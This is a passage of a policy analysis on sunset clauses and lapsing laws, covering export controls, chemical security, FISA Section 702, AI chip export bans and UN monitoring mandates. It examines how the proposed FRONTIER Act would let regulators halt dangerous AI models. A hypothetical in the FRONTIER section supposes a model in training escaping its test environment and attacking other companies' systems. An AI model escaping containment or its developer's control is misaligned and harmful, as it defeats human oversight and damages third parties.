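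Congress gradually repaired the enforcement gaps without renewing the Act. By 2017, a criminal violation of the emergency rules could bring 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative* (2017). A 2010 Iran sanctions law had also restored some of the agents' powers.

Congress's loss of control was harder to repair. The 1979 Act had required the president to renew foreign-policy controls every year and explain their aims to Congress. It had also required the government to lift security controls on goods that the target countries could easily buy elsewhere, unless the president found that lifting them would harm national security. After 1994 these duties depended on presidential orders, which a president could rewrite. A 1995 Clinton order set how other departments review export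 licences and appeal against decisions, and officials were still using that procedure in 2021. Presidents routinely renewed the emergency every year. Congress could end it only with a resolution that the president could veto, so in practice ending it took two-thirds of both chambers.

In August 2018 Congress replaced the Act with the Export Control Reform Act, passed as part of the annual defence bill. The new law has no expiry date. It kept existing regulations in force until officials changed them, and the Commerce Department has used it for the AI chip controls since 2022. Making the law permanent prevented further lapses but did not keep the rules current. The law required the government to identify and control "emerging and foundational technologies", but by mid-2021 the department had imposed only a handful of controls this way, and some members of Congress were complaining that this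 was too slow.

If the 2018 law lapsed or Congress repealed it, a president could probably fall back on IEEPA again. The Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* in February 2026 that a president cannot use IEEPA to impose tariffs, but the ruling leaves the fallback for export controls largely intact. IEEPA expressly allows a president to prohibit exports, whereas the tariffs depended on reading a power to tax into the word "regulate". A president relying on IEEPA alone could still refuse a chip licence, but could not impose a tariff like the 25 percent one on chips bound for China.

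The reasoning in an earlier ruling in the same litigation might have applied to more than tariffs. In May 2025 the Court of International Trade struck down some of the tariffs partly because they did not "deal with" the threat the president had declared. The higher courts decided the case on other grounds. Export controls would probably pass such a test anyway, because they directly restrict the foreign access that the emergency declarations describe.

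### Two laws with no fallback

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) worked rather like a compute threshold. A site that held more than a set quantity of any of about 300 listed chemicals had to report to the federal government. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ranked the sites by risk, and about 3,200 high-risk sites had to carry out security plans, accept inspections and submit the names of people with access to dangerous chemicals. The agency checked those names against the government's terrorist database.

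The programme's legal authority expired on 28 July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it. In the Senate, supporters asked for unanimous consent, which avoids days of debate but can be blocked by any one senator. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky objected.

Inspections and name checks stopped, and the agency could no longer make new sites report or existing ones follow their plans. It asked companies to keep their security measures in place and continued to offer free advice through a voluntary programme called ChemLock. Companies that had paid for fences and cameras had little reason to remove them. But they could not check names against the terrorist database themselves, and the agency's list of dangerous sites was bound to become less accurate as new ones opened. Two years later, Congress had still not restored the lapsed programme.

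The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from legal liability when they share information about cyberattacks with each other or the government, but does not oblige them to share anything. It expired on 30 September 2025, as a government shutdown began. The deal that ended the shutdown revived it until 30 January 2026. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports a second lapse before the latest extension, which runs until 11 December 2026.

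During the lapses, companies could still share information, but without the Act's protection. *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (The IT Nerd, 2026) reports that industry groups and federal officials warned that companies would share less. These predictions do not show how much sharing fell.

Businesses want the law back for the long term. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* that 35 industry groups are asking Congress to extend the protections through 2035. The White House has also called for a more permanent solution. Paul, who now chairs the Senate committee responsible, says any long-term renewal must include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

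These cases complicate the worry that a regulated industry will stall its regulator's renewal. The main chemical trade association wanted CFATS to continue, and businesses are campaigning hard for the cyber law. Industry support was not enough in either case, and the same senator obstructed both renewals.

### Berman's argument and Section 702

The legal scholar Emily Berman argues in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* (2013) that people who worry about excessive government power should be suspicious of sunset clauses, because these clauses help to entrench the powers they are supposed to limit. In her view, an expiry date makes a sweeping security law easier to pass, because doubtful legislators expect to reconsider it once the crisis has faded. The reconsideration then achieves little, which she attributes partly to mistaken assumptions about how circumstances will have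 changed by the expiry date, and partly to the president's dominant role in counterterrorism policy.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a good test because Congress has renewed it several times. The section, enacted in 2008, lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from American providers, including their messages with Americans, without a separate court order for each target. The FBI can search the results for an American's communications without a warrant, and most of the controversy concerns these searches.

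The early renewals support Berman. In 2012 Congress extended the power for five years without changing it. In 2018 it extended the power for another six years, adding a court-order requirement only for a narrow class of criminal cases.

The 2024 renewal was more substantial. An amendment to require a warrant failed in the House on a 212–212 tie. Congress then extended the power for two years and wrote the FBI's internal approval procedures for searches of Americans' data into law, but it also widened the range of companies that must assist with surveillance. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that, by the FBI's count, these searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose by about a third to 7,413 in 2025. The deadline doesn't explain all of the fall, because the FBI already had the procedures, but putting them into law made them harder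 to abandon.

Lauenroth (2025), in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, disagrees with Berman and treats the repeated renewals of Section 702 as evidence that sunsets improve deliberation. Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets?* offers another counterexample, the 2015 law that ended the government's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Congress passed it two years after Edward Snowden revealed the programme, when an approaching expiry date forced a decision. Kysar (2011) is closer to Berman and doubts that temporary laws generally give legislators better information or more flexibility. Part of Berman's argument may be impossible to settle, since nobody knows whether Congress would have passed a permanent Section 702 in 2008.

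The power lapsed when its statute expired on 12 June 2026. In April, lawmakers who wanted a warrant rule had blocked a long renewal, and Congress agreed to extensions of ten days and then about six weeks. President Trump then chose Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies, and Democrats refused to extend the power under those circumstances, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring*. A House vote then failed. Berman had expected a president's influence to keep such powers in force, but Trump's choice of official helped to end this one.

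Surveillance under Section 702 continued after the law lapsed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that a transition clause keeps existing court authorisations and orders to companies in force until their own end dates. The surveillance court had approved a year of collection on 17 March, so the agencies can continue until March 2027. When a predecessor law expired in 2008, Yahoo refused to comply with an order issued under it, but the court ruled that the order was still valid.

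After March the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. It had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. In June two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Such an order would revive the method presidents used for export controls.

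Supporters of Section 702 hope to restore it in this year's defence bill. Baratta (2026) says in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that they want to act before a new Democratic majority takes office and probably demands reforms. As of 18 November, congressional negotiators had not settled the matter. So far the lapse has neither stopped the surveillance nor produced a warrant rule, but the reformers have more leverage than they had after any earlier renewal. A quick extension without changes would remove most of that leverage and be strong evidence that Berman is right.

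### What decides the outcome

The results differ mainly because of what happened on the day after each law expired.

| Law | What replaced it | Who lost most | What blocked renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export Administration Act | Emergency powers | Congress, and at first enforcement agents | Disagreement over how strict controls should be |
| CFATS | Voluntary measures | People near chemical sites | One senator's objection |
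| 2015 cyber law | Unprotected sharing, then short extensions | Companies that share information | A committee chairman's demand |
| Section 702 | Court approval that lasts until March 2027 | Few people so far | Disputes over warrants and a nominee |

A legislator will usually support a renewal bill only if it is better than what happens without it. If a president can keep nearly the same rules in force, supporters of those rules lose very little from a lapse and can hold out for the bill they want. Their opponents can do the same. This is why the export control debate could continue for decades, and why a legislature can lose its influence when the fallback is strong, while the regulator is almost unaffected.

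When a law lapses without a fallback, somebody is hurt, but the law is renewed only if those people can overcome a veto player, meaning anyone whose agreement the renewal needs. Residents near a chemical plant may not know that inspections have stopped. Companies that lose legal protection notice at once and can hire lobbyists, which may help explain why the cyber law keeps getting short extensions while CFATS did not. Those extensions were also easier to enact because Congress attached them to spending bills it had to pass.

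### A statute for data-centre reporting

If a law requiring data-centre operators to report large chip clusters or training runs lapsed, the government would have a much weaker fallback than it has for chip export controls. IEEPA applies to property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, so it would not cover an American company training its own model at home with no foreign involvement. Biden's 2023 order relied instead on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industry for national defence. A future president could try to use that law again, but would have to want the reports, and most of the law also lapses unless Congress periodically renews it.

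A lapse would therefore probably resemble the end of CFATS. Responsible companies might keep reporting voluntarily, but a company with something to hide would stop. Most of the harm would fall on the public, which would not see it. Operators would save money, so they would have little reason to lobby for renewal unless the statute also gave them something they valued, such as legal protection for sharing safety information with competitors. That benefit would also give them a reason to bargain over the rest of the law, so it is a poor substitute for better renewal rules.

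Section 702 is a more useful model. Congress could let the agency issue year-long reporting orders that remain valid if the statute expires. An order issued in March would stay in force for nine months after a June lapse, giving Congress time to resolve a dispute that had nothing to do with data centres. The orders should cover every site above a given size. If they named individual companies, a data centre that opened during the lapse would escape them, just as new chemical sites escaped CFATS. However, a softer deadline puts less pressure on Congress, which has already let half a year pass without resolving Section 702.

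Two other duties should have no expiry date. One is the government's duty to protect information that companies have already reported, since the export control lapse left that protection open to legal attack. The other is the operators' duty to keep basic records of large training runs for several years, so that if reporting lapsed and Congress later restored it, officials could ask what had happened in the meantime.

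The statute should also guarantee a vote on renewal in both chambers by a fixed date, with limited debate, so that a single senator could not block it. Either chamber can change its own rules, so the guarantee would not be absolute. It would still have helped CFATS, which had overwhelming support in the House but never got a clean vote in the Senate.

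## Temporary bans and emergency orders

Congress can also put an end date on a single ban, order or power while leaving the regulator and its statute in place. A lapse then does less damage than the end of the chemical security programme did, because the staff, the files and the rest of the law remain.

Two bills from 2026 use temporary restrictions for opposite purposes. The FRONTIER Act would let the government stop work on a dangerous AI model for a few months at a time, with end dates to keep officials from restricting too much. The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of the strongest chips to China, in case officials are too permissive. The Senate added an end date to that ban only as the bill advanced.

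### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill sponsored by U.S. Representative Jay Obernolte, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of such a model if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be that the model contributes, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, including help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control.

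The Secretary can act quickly by issuing a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip both if the danger is too imminent to wait, and must then explain why in writing. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To extend the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order, which requires a written finding with facts and reasons and ends after 90 days. The Secretary can renew a final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal needs a new finding "based on the facts as they exist at the time of renewal".

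A developer can demand a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary then has to show that "adequate evidence" supports it. But the Secretary also decides the outcome and can choose the officer who runs the hearing. Courts cannot review a provisional order until a final one has replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. After that, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which may overturn the order if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. Congress receives a copy of every order within three days and a report on the use of the power every six months, but it has no vote.

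The Secretary could issue a final order only while the provisional order was still in force, and could not issue a second provisional order over the same conduct unless the facts had materially changed. If the 45 days ran out without a final order, the developer could resume work. No other federal official, including the president, could step in, because section 8 would be the federal government's only way to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill therefore has no fallback like the one that kept export controls in force.

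### An order against a training run

Suppose a developer is training a model and has already used more than 10^26 operations. The bill requires the largest developers to hire a licensed outside auditor, and this developer's auditor finds that the model has been breaking out of its test environment and attacking other companies' computers. The auditor must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The timetable below starts when the Secretary serves the order.

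| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves a provisional order without notice. It takes effect at once, and training stops. |
| 3 | Deadline for sending Congress a copy. |
| 10 | The developer applies for a hearing on the last day allowed. |
| 40 | Deadline for the Secretary's decision on the hearing. The Secretary upholds the order. |
| 44 | The Secretary issues a final order, one day before the provisional order would run out. |
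| 50 | The developer sues. Training remains suspended. |
| 60 | Deadline for the court to set a schedule. |
| 100 | The developer has built stronger containment and asks the Secretary to lift the order. |
| 114 | Deadline for an answer. The Secretary refuses because tests of the containment are unfinished. |
| 130 | The Secretary makes a new finding and renews the order for 90 days. |
| 133 | Deadline for sending Congress the renewal. |
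| 134 | The first 90 days end and the renewed period begins. |
| 224 | The order lapses unless the Secretary has renewed it again. |

If renewed once, the order stops the run for more than seven months. The developer could have sped up the early stages by applying on day 1. That would have forced a decision by day 31, and the provisional order would have ended no more than a week after that decision.

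The order covers the model, modified versions of it and, unless the Secretary decides otherwise, later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. The developer could still use the same data centre to train something unrelated. A mistaken order would harm the developer, since competitors would have seven months to pull ahead, but it would do less harm than closing the site.

The bill provides for a hearing only on a provisional order, so the developer gets no new hearing when the Secretary renews the order on day 130. The developer can ask the Secretary to lift the order, or it can sue and try to show that the renewal was unlawful. This weakness in the timetable in effect moves the burden of proof from the government to the developer when the original evidence is oldest. A better rule would require a new hearing at every renewal, before an officer whom the Secretary does not choose.

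The Secretary's power under the bill may also start too late. The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a developer could argue that the Secretary has no power over a run that has not yet passed that threshold. Stopping a run early wastes less computing and may be safer.

### Forty years of renewing emergencies

Congress has tried compulsory renewal before. In the 1970s a Senate inquiry found that four presidential emergencies were still in force, one dating from 1933. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to prevent this. An emergency now ends on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice of continuation in the preceding 90 days. The Act also requires both chambers to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending the emergency.

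Presidents have found renewal easy. By the mid-2020s more than forty emergencies were in force at once, which meant a renewal every week or two on average. President Carter declared one in November 1979 over the hostage crisis in Iran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but later presidents of both parties kept renewing the emergency for more than four decades.

The National Emergencies Act requires Congress to meet every six months to consider ending each emergency, but Congress ignored this requirement for most of the Act's history. In 2019 it twice passed resolutions to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and Trump vetoed both. By the end of 2025 it had used the Act to end only one emergency, for COVID-19. President Biden signed the resolution in April 2023, about a month before he had planned to end the emergency himself.

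Legislators can avoid even a guaranteed vote. The Act gives resolutions to end an emergency a fast track, with deadlines in calendar days. In March 2025, to avoid a vote on an emergency behind some of Trump's tariffs, the House adopted a rule that the remaining days of that year's session would not count as calendar days for this purpose.

This record is a warning, but the number of renewals overstates the failure. Most of the emergencies support economic sanctions, which Congress often wants to continue, and letting one lapse could release a hostile government's frozen assets. The Act also never required a fresh finding in the FRONTIER sense. To renew an emergency, a president has to give notice that it continues, but does not have to present new evidence or meet a test that a court would apply.

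An order under the FRONTIER Act would be harder to renew out of habit than a national emergency. It would last 90 days instead of a year, and it would have to state from the start what would end it. It would also fall on a rich company with strong reasons to sue, whereas the burden of a national emergency is often spread widely or falls on foreigners with little influence in Washington.

A required finding is still a weak check on an official who has already decided what to do. PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that, despite the certifications in the January 2026 chip rule, the Commerce Department approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, two companies that the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military. The department approved about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million chips that Nvidia and AMD had asked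 to sell in those applications, but the conditions did not exclude the customers that most worried the rule's critics.

Some reformers would end an emergency after a short period unless Congress approved it. Senator Mike Lee's ARTICLE ONE Act, first introduced in 2019, set that period at 30 days. Such a rule would suit broad emergency powers better than orders against a single AI model, because a developer could escape an order just by delaying the vote. One senator's objection was enough to end the chemical security programme. A hearing before an independent officer would test the evidence without letting the developer benefit from a delayed vote.

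### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, and it has changed several times since. In the committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* (2025), Mast presented it as a way to give Congress the same oversight of AI chips that it has over arms sales. The version he offered for the House defence bill in June 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), combines a permanent review process with much blunter measures.

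It would ban licences for the strongest data-centre chips to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, with no end date in the ban itself and no waiver. The main threshold is a score of 21,000 on the Commerce Department's measure of processing performance, which catches Nvidia's Blackwell chips but not the H200. For chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, the threshold drops to 4,800. The lower threshold is meant to stop Nvidia from designing another chip like the H20 to fit just under the limit. It would also mean that the department could license an H200 but not a weaker chip first marketed after that date if it scored above 4,800.

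The government would have to give Congress 30 days' notice, or 60 in the summer, of each licence for the H200 and similar chips. It would also have to certify that the buyer will not help the military of a country of concern. All existing licences for such sales would end when the bill became law. That might change little at first, since Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China by November despite its approvals.

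The department would then have to refuse every new application within one business day, until 14 days after the administration sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". The bill sets no deadline for the strategy, but the freeze gives an administration that wants to sell chips a reason to write it quickly. Congress has no power to reject the strategy, however, so even a thin one would end the freeze.

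The strategy also starts a 24-month lock on the chip thresholds, during which officials could not change them. The version introduced in the U.S. Congress in December 2025 had set 18 months. After the lock, a change would need a majority vote of an interagency committee, consultation with Congress and an updated strategy, and it could not harm national security. The lock would also prevent officials from tightening the thresholds if a new kind of chip fell outside them.

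The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren introduced in April with four colleagues, had the same ban, freeze and 24-month lock. By July, the version in the Senate's defence bill limited the ban to 18 months. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) presents it as confirming and extending Trump's policy on the strongest chips. *Tech* (2026), a news report that the Office of Senator Jim Banks republished, describes the change as a cut from two years. The ban in the April bill had no end date, so the two years probably refers to the lock. It is unclear whether the shorter ban won any votes.

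In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a defence bill that the full House had passed with one that had only cleared a Senate committee. The administration remained unenthusiastic about going further, and on 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sales of older Nvidia chips needed no more restrictions. Congressional leaders nevertheless agreed to add the OVERWATCH Act to the final package. Faisal reports that the agreed version bans Blackwell-class sales for at least 18 months, gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and restricts Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres. As of 5 December, it was uncertain whether the cancelled licences, the freeze and the lock would remain in the final text.

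### A lasting process or a firm ban

Khawam thinks that Congress should have applied the review process to the strongest chips too, instead of banning them. A ban reflects one assessment of the threat at one political moment, and it can stay in force after the technology changes simply because Congress has not acted to repeal it. Khawam argues that the law on arms sales has lasted for 50 years partly because it sets "a process rather than a policy outcome". Officials discuss proposed sales with congressional committees in private and can quietly drop one that would meet strong opposition.

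Supporters of a ban reply that Congress would nearly always lose under this process. Blocking a licence requires a law, which the president can veto, and Congress has never blocked an arms sale this way. Khawam concedes that the informal talks work only if the president accepts them as legitimate, and that the bill's drafters probably could not count on that. He also accepts that the ban needs no emergency waiver, because no plausible emergency would require the United States to rush AI chips to China.

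FDD Action's *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), a campaign group's endorsement of the bill, cites estimates by Chris McGuire that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and will be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. On these figures, selling China three million H200s in 2026 would have given it more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029. Actual sales were far smaller, so the estimate shows what the policy could have done rather than what it did. A widening gap would still make each licence for a top American chip more valuable to China.

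Khawam is right about permanent law, but the supporters have the better argument for the next few years. Commerce has already approved sales to companies on the Pentagon's list, and it can allow a delayed sale later but cannot recall a lost chip. A temporary ban alongside a permanent review process would address much of Khawam's objection, because the licensing system would still exist when the ban ended. Commerce could then keep refusing licences for the strongest chips or begin to grant them.

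The end date is the main weakness of the 18-month version. If the period begins when the president signs the bill in late December 2026, it will end in June 2028. Trump would then regain discretion over the strongest chips for his last seven months in office. Congress could instead end the ban in mid-2029, which would give the next president a few months to decide on a replacement. The thresholds would be older by then, and some of the banned chips might have become ordinary. But an outdated ban mostly costs chipmakers revenue, and Nvidia has already told investors to expect none from China.

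### Overriding state laws for three years

Congress can also put an end date on a benefit to the industry. AI developers generally prefer one federal law to many state ones, and a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws for only three years. The FRONTIER Act's override has no end date. According to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, it is aimed at state laws on frontier AI safety such as those in California, New York and Illinois.

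A three-year limit on a federal override of state laws makes the industry ask Congress for an extension, so lawmakers could demand stronger federal rules in return. Letting the override expire is also fairly safe, because an override normally does not repeal state laws, and states could start enforcing them again. A time limit on an export ban has the opposite effect, because companies that want to sell benefit when the ban expires.

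The limit would work less well if Congress extended the override at the last minute in a spending bill, as it has done with the law on sharing cyber threats. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by requiring a public report on the federal rules several months before the three years ended. States would also need to keep some staff who understand frontier AI during the override, or they would regain powers they could no longer use.

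## Expiring mandates in international monitoring

International monitoring bodies often depend on governments that nobody can outvote. The United Nations Security Council cannot pass a resolution if any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) votes against it. If the Council sets up a team of investigators for one year, any one of the five can end the team's work by vetoing its renewal. A joint body that counted AI chips in rival states would probably face the same problem, because neither the United States nor China is likely to join a body that could overrule it.

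### The North Korea panel

The Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea after its first nuclear test in 2006. After the second test, in 2009, the Council set up a panel of eight experts to investigate breaches. The sanctions had no end date, but the Council had to renew the panel's mandate every year. It did so unanimously for 14 years, and the panel published 20 reports.

In March 2024 Russia vetoed the next renewal of the panel's mandate. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel* summarises the debate, in which two explanations emerged. Russia's representative argued that the sanctions were out of date and that the panel had become a Western weapon that relied on newspaper headlines and poor photographs. The American representative replied that the panel had begun to report on Russia's own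 breaches. North Korea had been sending Russia ammunition for its war in Ukraine since September 2023. The timing favours the American explanation, because Russia had voted for renewal a year earlier, when the sanctions were nearly as old.

Russia had also asked for a one-year expiry date on the sanctions themselves, which would have let it end them alone by vetoing their renewal. The existing rule is also one-sided, because sanctions with no end date stay in force until the Council votes to lift them, and the United States can veto that. A veto protects whatever happens by default, so the dispute over the expiry date was about whose veto would decide if the sanctions continued.

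The panel closed on 30 April 2024. Earlier that month, three of its experts had travelled to Ukraine to examine the remains of a missile that hit Kharkiv, and they reportedly identified it as North Korean.

In October 2024 eleven governments, including those of the United States, Japan and South Korea, formed the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to continue the work outside the UN. 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025) describes the benefits and drawbacks of the change. Russia and China could keep findings about their own companies out of the UN's public reports, but they have no such power over the new team, whose first report dealt mainly with military cooperation between Russia and North Korea. However, the Russian and Chinese experts had also challenged their colleagues' evidence, which made the findings they accepted more convincing. Neutral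 governments also have less reason to answer questions from a group that the UN did not appoint.

The new team relies heavily on what its members' governments tell it. MSMT's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025) cites an unnamed member state's figure of up to 9 million rounds of ammunition delivered by North Korea in 2024 alone. It also cites an estimate of 4.2 to 5.8 million rounds over a longer period by the Open Source Centre, a research group. The Centre counted fewer types of ammunition, which may explain the gap, but outsiders cannot check the higher figure.

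The MSMT has tried to make up for its weaker standing. Before publishing *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), it warned 35 countries and gave them a chance to respond. Some Council members still appear to consider the team less authoritative than a UN panel, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The UN committee that oversees the sanctions had no chair that month because Council members could not agree on who should lead which committee.

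The sanctions remain binding on every UN member, but enforcement has weakened. A human rights group in Seoul found that North Korea's banned coal exports had rebounded, helped by a shipping network through China and Russia (AsiaOne, *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses*, 2026). The end of the panel is probably only part of the reason. Russia was already breaking the sanctions before it closed the panel, and better reports would not have made it stop.

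### The Syria mechanism

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the global ban on these weapons, could establish whether someone had used them in Syria but had no mandate to say who. In 2015 the UN Security Council unanimously created a Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, to identify those responsible. The Council renewed the mechanism for another year in 2016.

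In April 2017 a chemical attack killed dozens of people in Khan Sheikhoun, a town held by opponents of the Syrian government, a Russian ally. The mechanism was due to report on the attack by 26 October, and its mandate ran until 17 November. Russia wanted to discuss the report before voting on renewal, according to Gulf Times' *Russia vetoes inquiry over Syria gas attacks*, and vetoed an early renewal on 24 October. The report then blamed the Syrian government. On 16 November Russia vetoed a second attempt at a one-year renewal, and a rival draft also failed. The next day Japan proposed a 30-day extension to allow further talks, but Russia vetoed that too, as UN News' *Security Council fails at fresh attempt to renew panel* reports.

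Russia's request to see the report first resembles the practice in Texas, where legislators read a review before they decide whether to keep an agency. The difference is that agencies under review in Texas have no vote, while in the Security Council an ally of the accused government could close the investigation because it disliked the findings. Investigators who know this have a reason to soften their conclusions as the renewal date approaches, though the Syria team evidently did not.

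The OPCW's member states partly made up for the loss in June 2018, when they voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation's own staff identify attackers, under rules that give no state a veto. Seven months had passed since the earlier mandate expired, and in that time there had been a chlorine attack on the town of Douma. The new OPCW team did not name the Syrian air force as responsible for that attack until January 2023. Syria's government refused to deal with the team, which also lacked the Security Council's backing.

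Monitoring of Syria recovered better than monitoring of North Korea because a treaty organisation with trained staff and a separate voting system already existed. No comparable organisation exists for AI chips.

### New START and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, came into force in February 2011 for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five years. Each side could deploy up to 1,550 warheads. To verify compliance, the treaty allowed each side 18 on-site inspections a year and required regular exchanges of data. Presidents Biden and Putin agreed to the full extension in early 2021, days before the treaty was due to expire.

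Most of the monitoring under New START ended long before the treaty did. The United States and Russia halted inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In early 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation over American support for Ukraine, and Russia stopped sending data, notifications of weapons movements and missile-test measurements. The United States responded in kind. The limits still largely held for three more years. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* cites State Department findings that Russia did not engage in large-scale activity above them, though it may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of 2024. American officials had to infer this from satellites and other intelligence.

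New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year, without verification. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that President Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied. A few days after the expiry, Russia's foreign minister told parliament that Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did. The Trump administration wants a new treaty that also covers Russia's short-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal, but China has refused to join negotiations at this stage. Although the end date had been known for five years, it did not lead to a better treaty in time.

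The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) also began with a fixed term. It took effect in 1970 and required a conference after 25 years to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for further fixed periods. In May 1995 its members extended it indefinitely without a vote. Some countries without nuclear weapons had wanted a series of shorter extensions, which would have let them threaten to let the treaty lapse if the nuclear powers did not disarm. They settled for a set of disarmament principles, a resolution on the Middle East and stronger review conferences, which members hold every five years.

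Those countries did lose leverage. The review conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document, partly because of disputes over disarmament. But the treaty survived each failure, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) kept inspecting civilian nuclear sites. A similar deadlock in the Security Council would have closed the North Korea panel.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's indefinite duration does not stop a determined state from leaving. A member can withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in 1993, changed its mind before the period ended, and left in 2003. The United States and several other members still do not accept that it left lawfully. North Korea did have to announce its withdrawal, which gave other governments some warning before its first nuclear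 test.

### Snapback in the Iran nuclear deal

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and closer inspection. In return, Security Council resolution 2231 lifted the UN's earlier sanctions. Many of the limits had end dates, and the resolution itself was due to expire on 18 October 2025. Western governments worried that Iran might cheat and that Russia or China would then veto new sanctions. The resolution therefore included a "snapback", which reversed the usual effect of a veto, as UN News (2025) explains.

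1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council that another participant is seriously failing to meet its commitments.
2. Within 30 days, the Council must vote on a resolution to *continue* the relief from sanctions.
3. If that resolution fails, the old sanctions return automatically when the 30 days are up.

A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto their continued suspension, but a member that opposed the sanctions could not use its veto to block their return. The right to use this snapback mechanism would end when resolution 2231 expired.

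France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the snapback on 28 August 2025. They offered to postpone the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, cooperated with IAEA inspectors and dealt with concerns about its enriched uranium. On 19 September the resolution to continue sanctions relief received four of the nine votes it needed, with nine against, so nobody had to use a veto. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deal's timetable by six months failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September.

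The legal dispute was about who could use the mechanism and whether they had used it properly. Britain argued that the resolution required only that a participant give notice of what it believed was a serious breach. Russia called the three European countries "chronic violators" of the deal, and China argued that the United States had caused the crisis by leaving it in 2018, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. Iran called the attempt to revive the sanctions "null and void".

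Britain's reading of the text is stronger. The resolution leaves the judgement to the complaining state and does not require that state to have kept its own promises. But the word "participant" matters. When the United States tried to trigger the snapback in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, nearly all the other Council members rejected the attempt. Iran's complaint about fairness is stronger than its legal case, because American sanctions had already deprived it of most of the trade it was promised.

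The snapback restored the sanctions, but it had weaknesses. It was due to expire on 18 October and took 30 days to complete, so the Europeans could not wait until late September to start it. They had to act while, according to France, Iran would not reveal where 450 kilograms of enriched uranium were. Rivals could also refuse to recognise the result. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* records Russia's representative insisting that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback". Sanctions that formally bind every state therefore depend on which states choose to enforce them.

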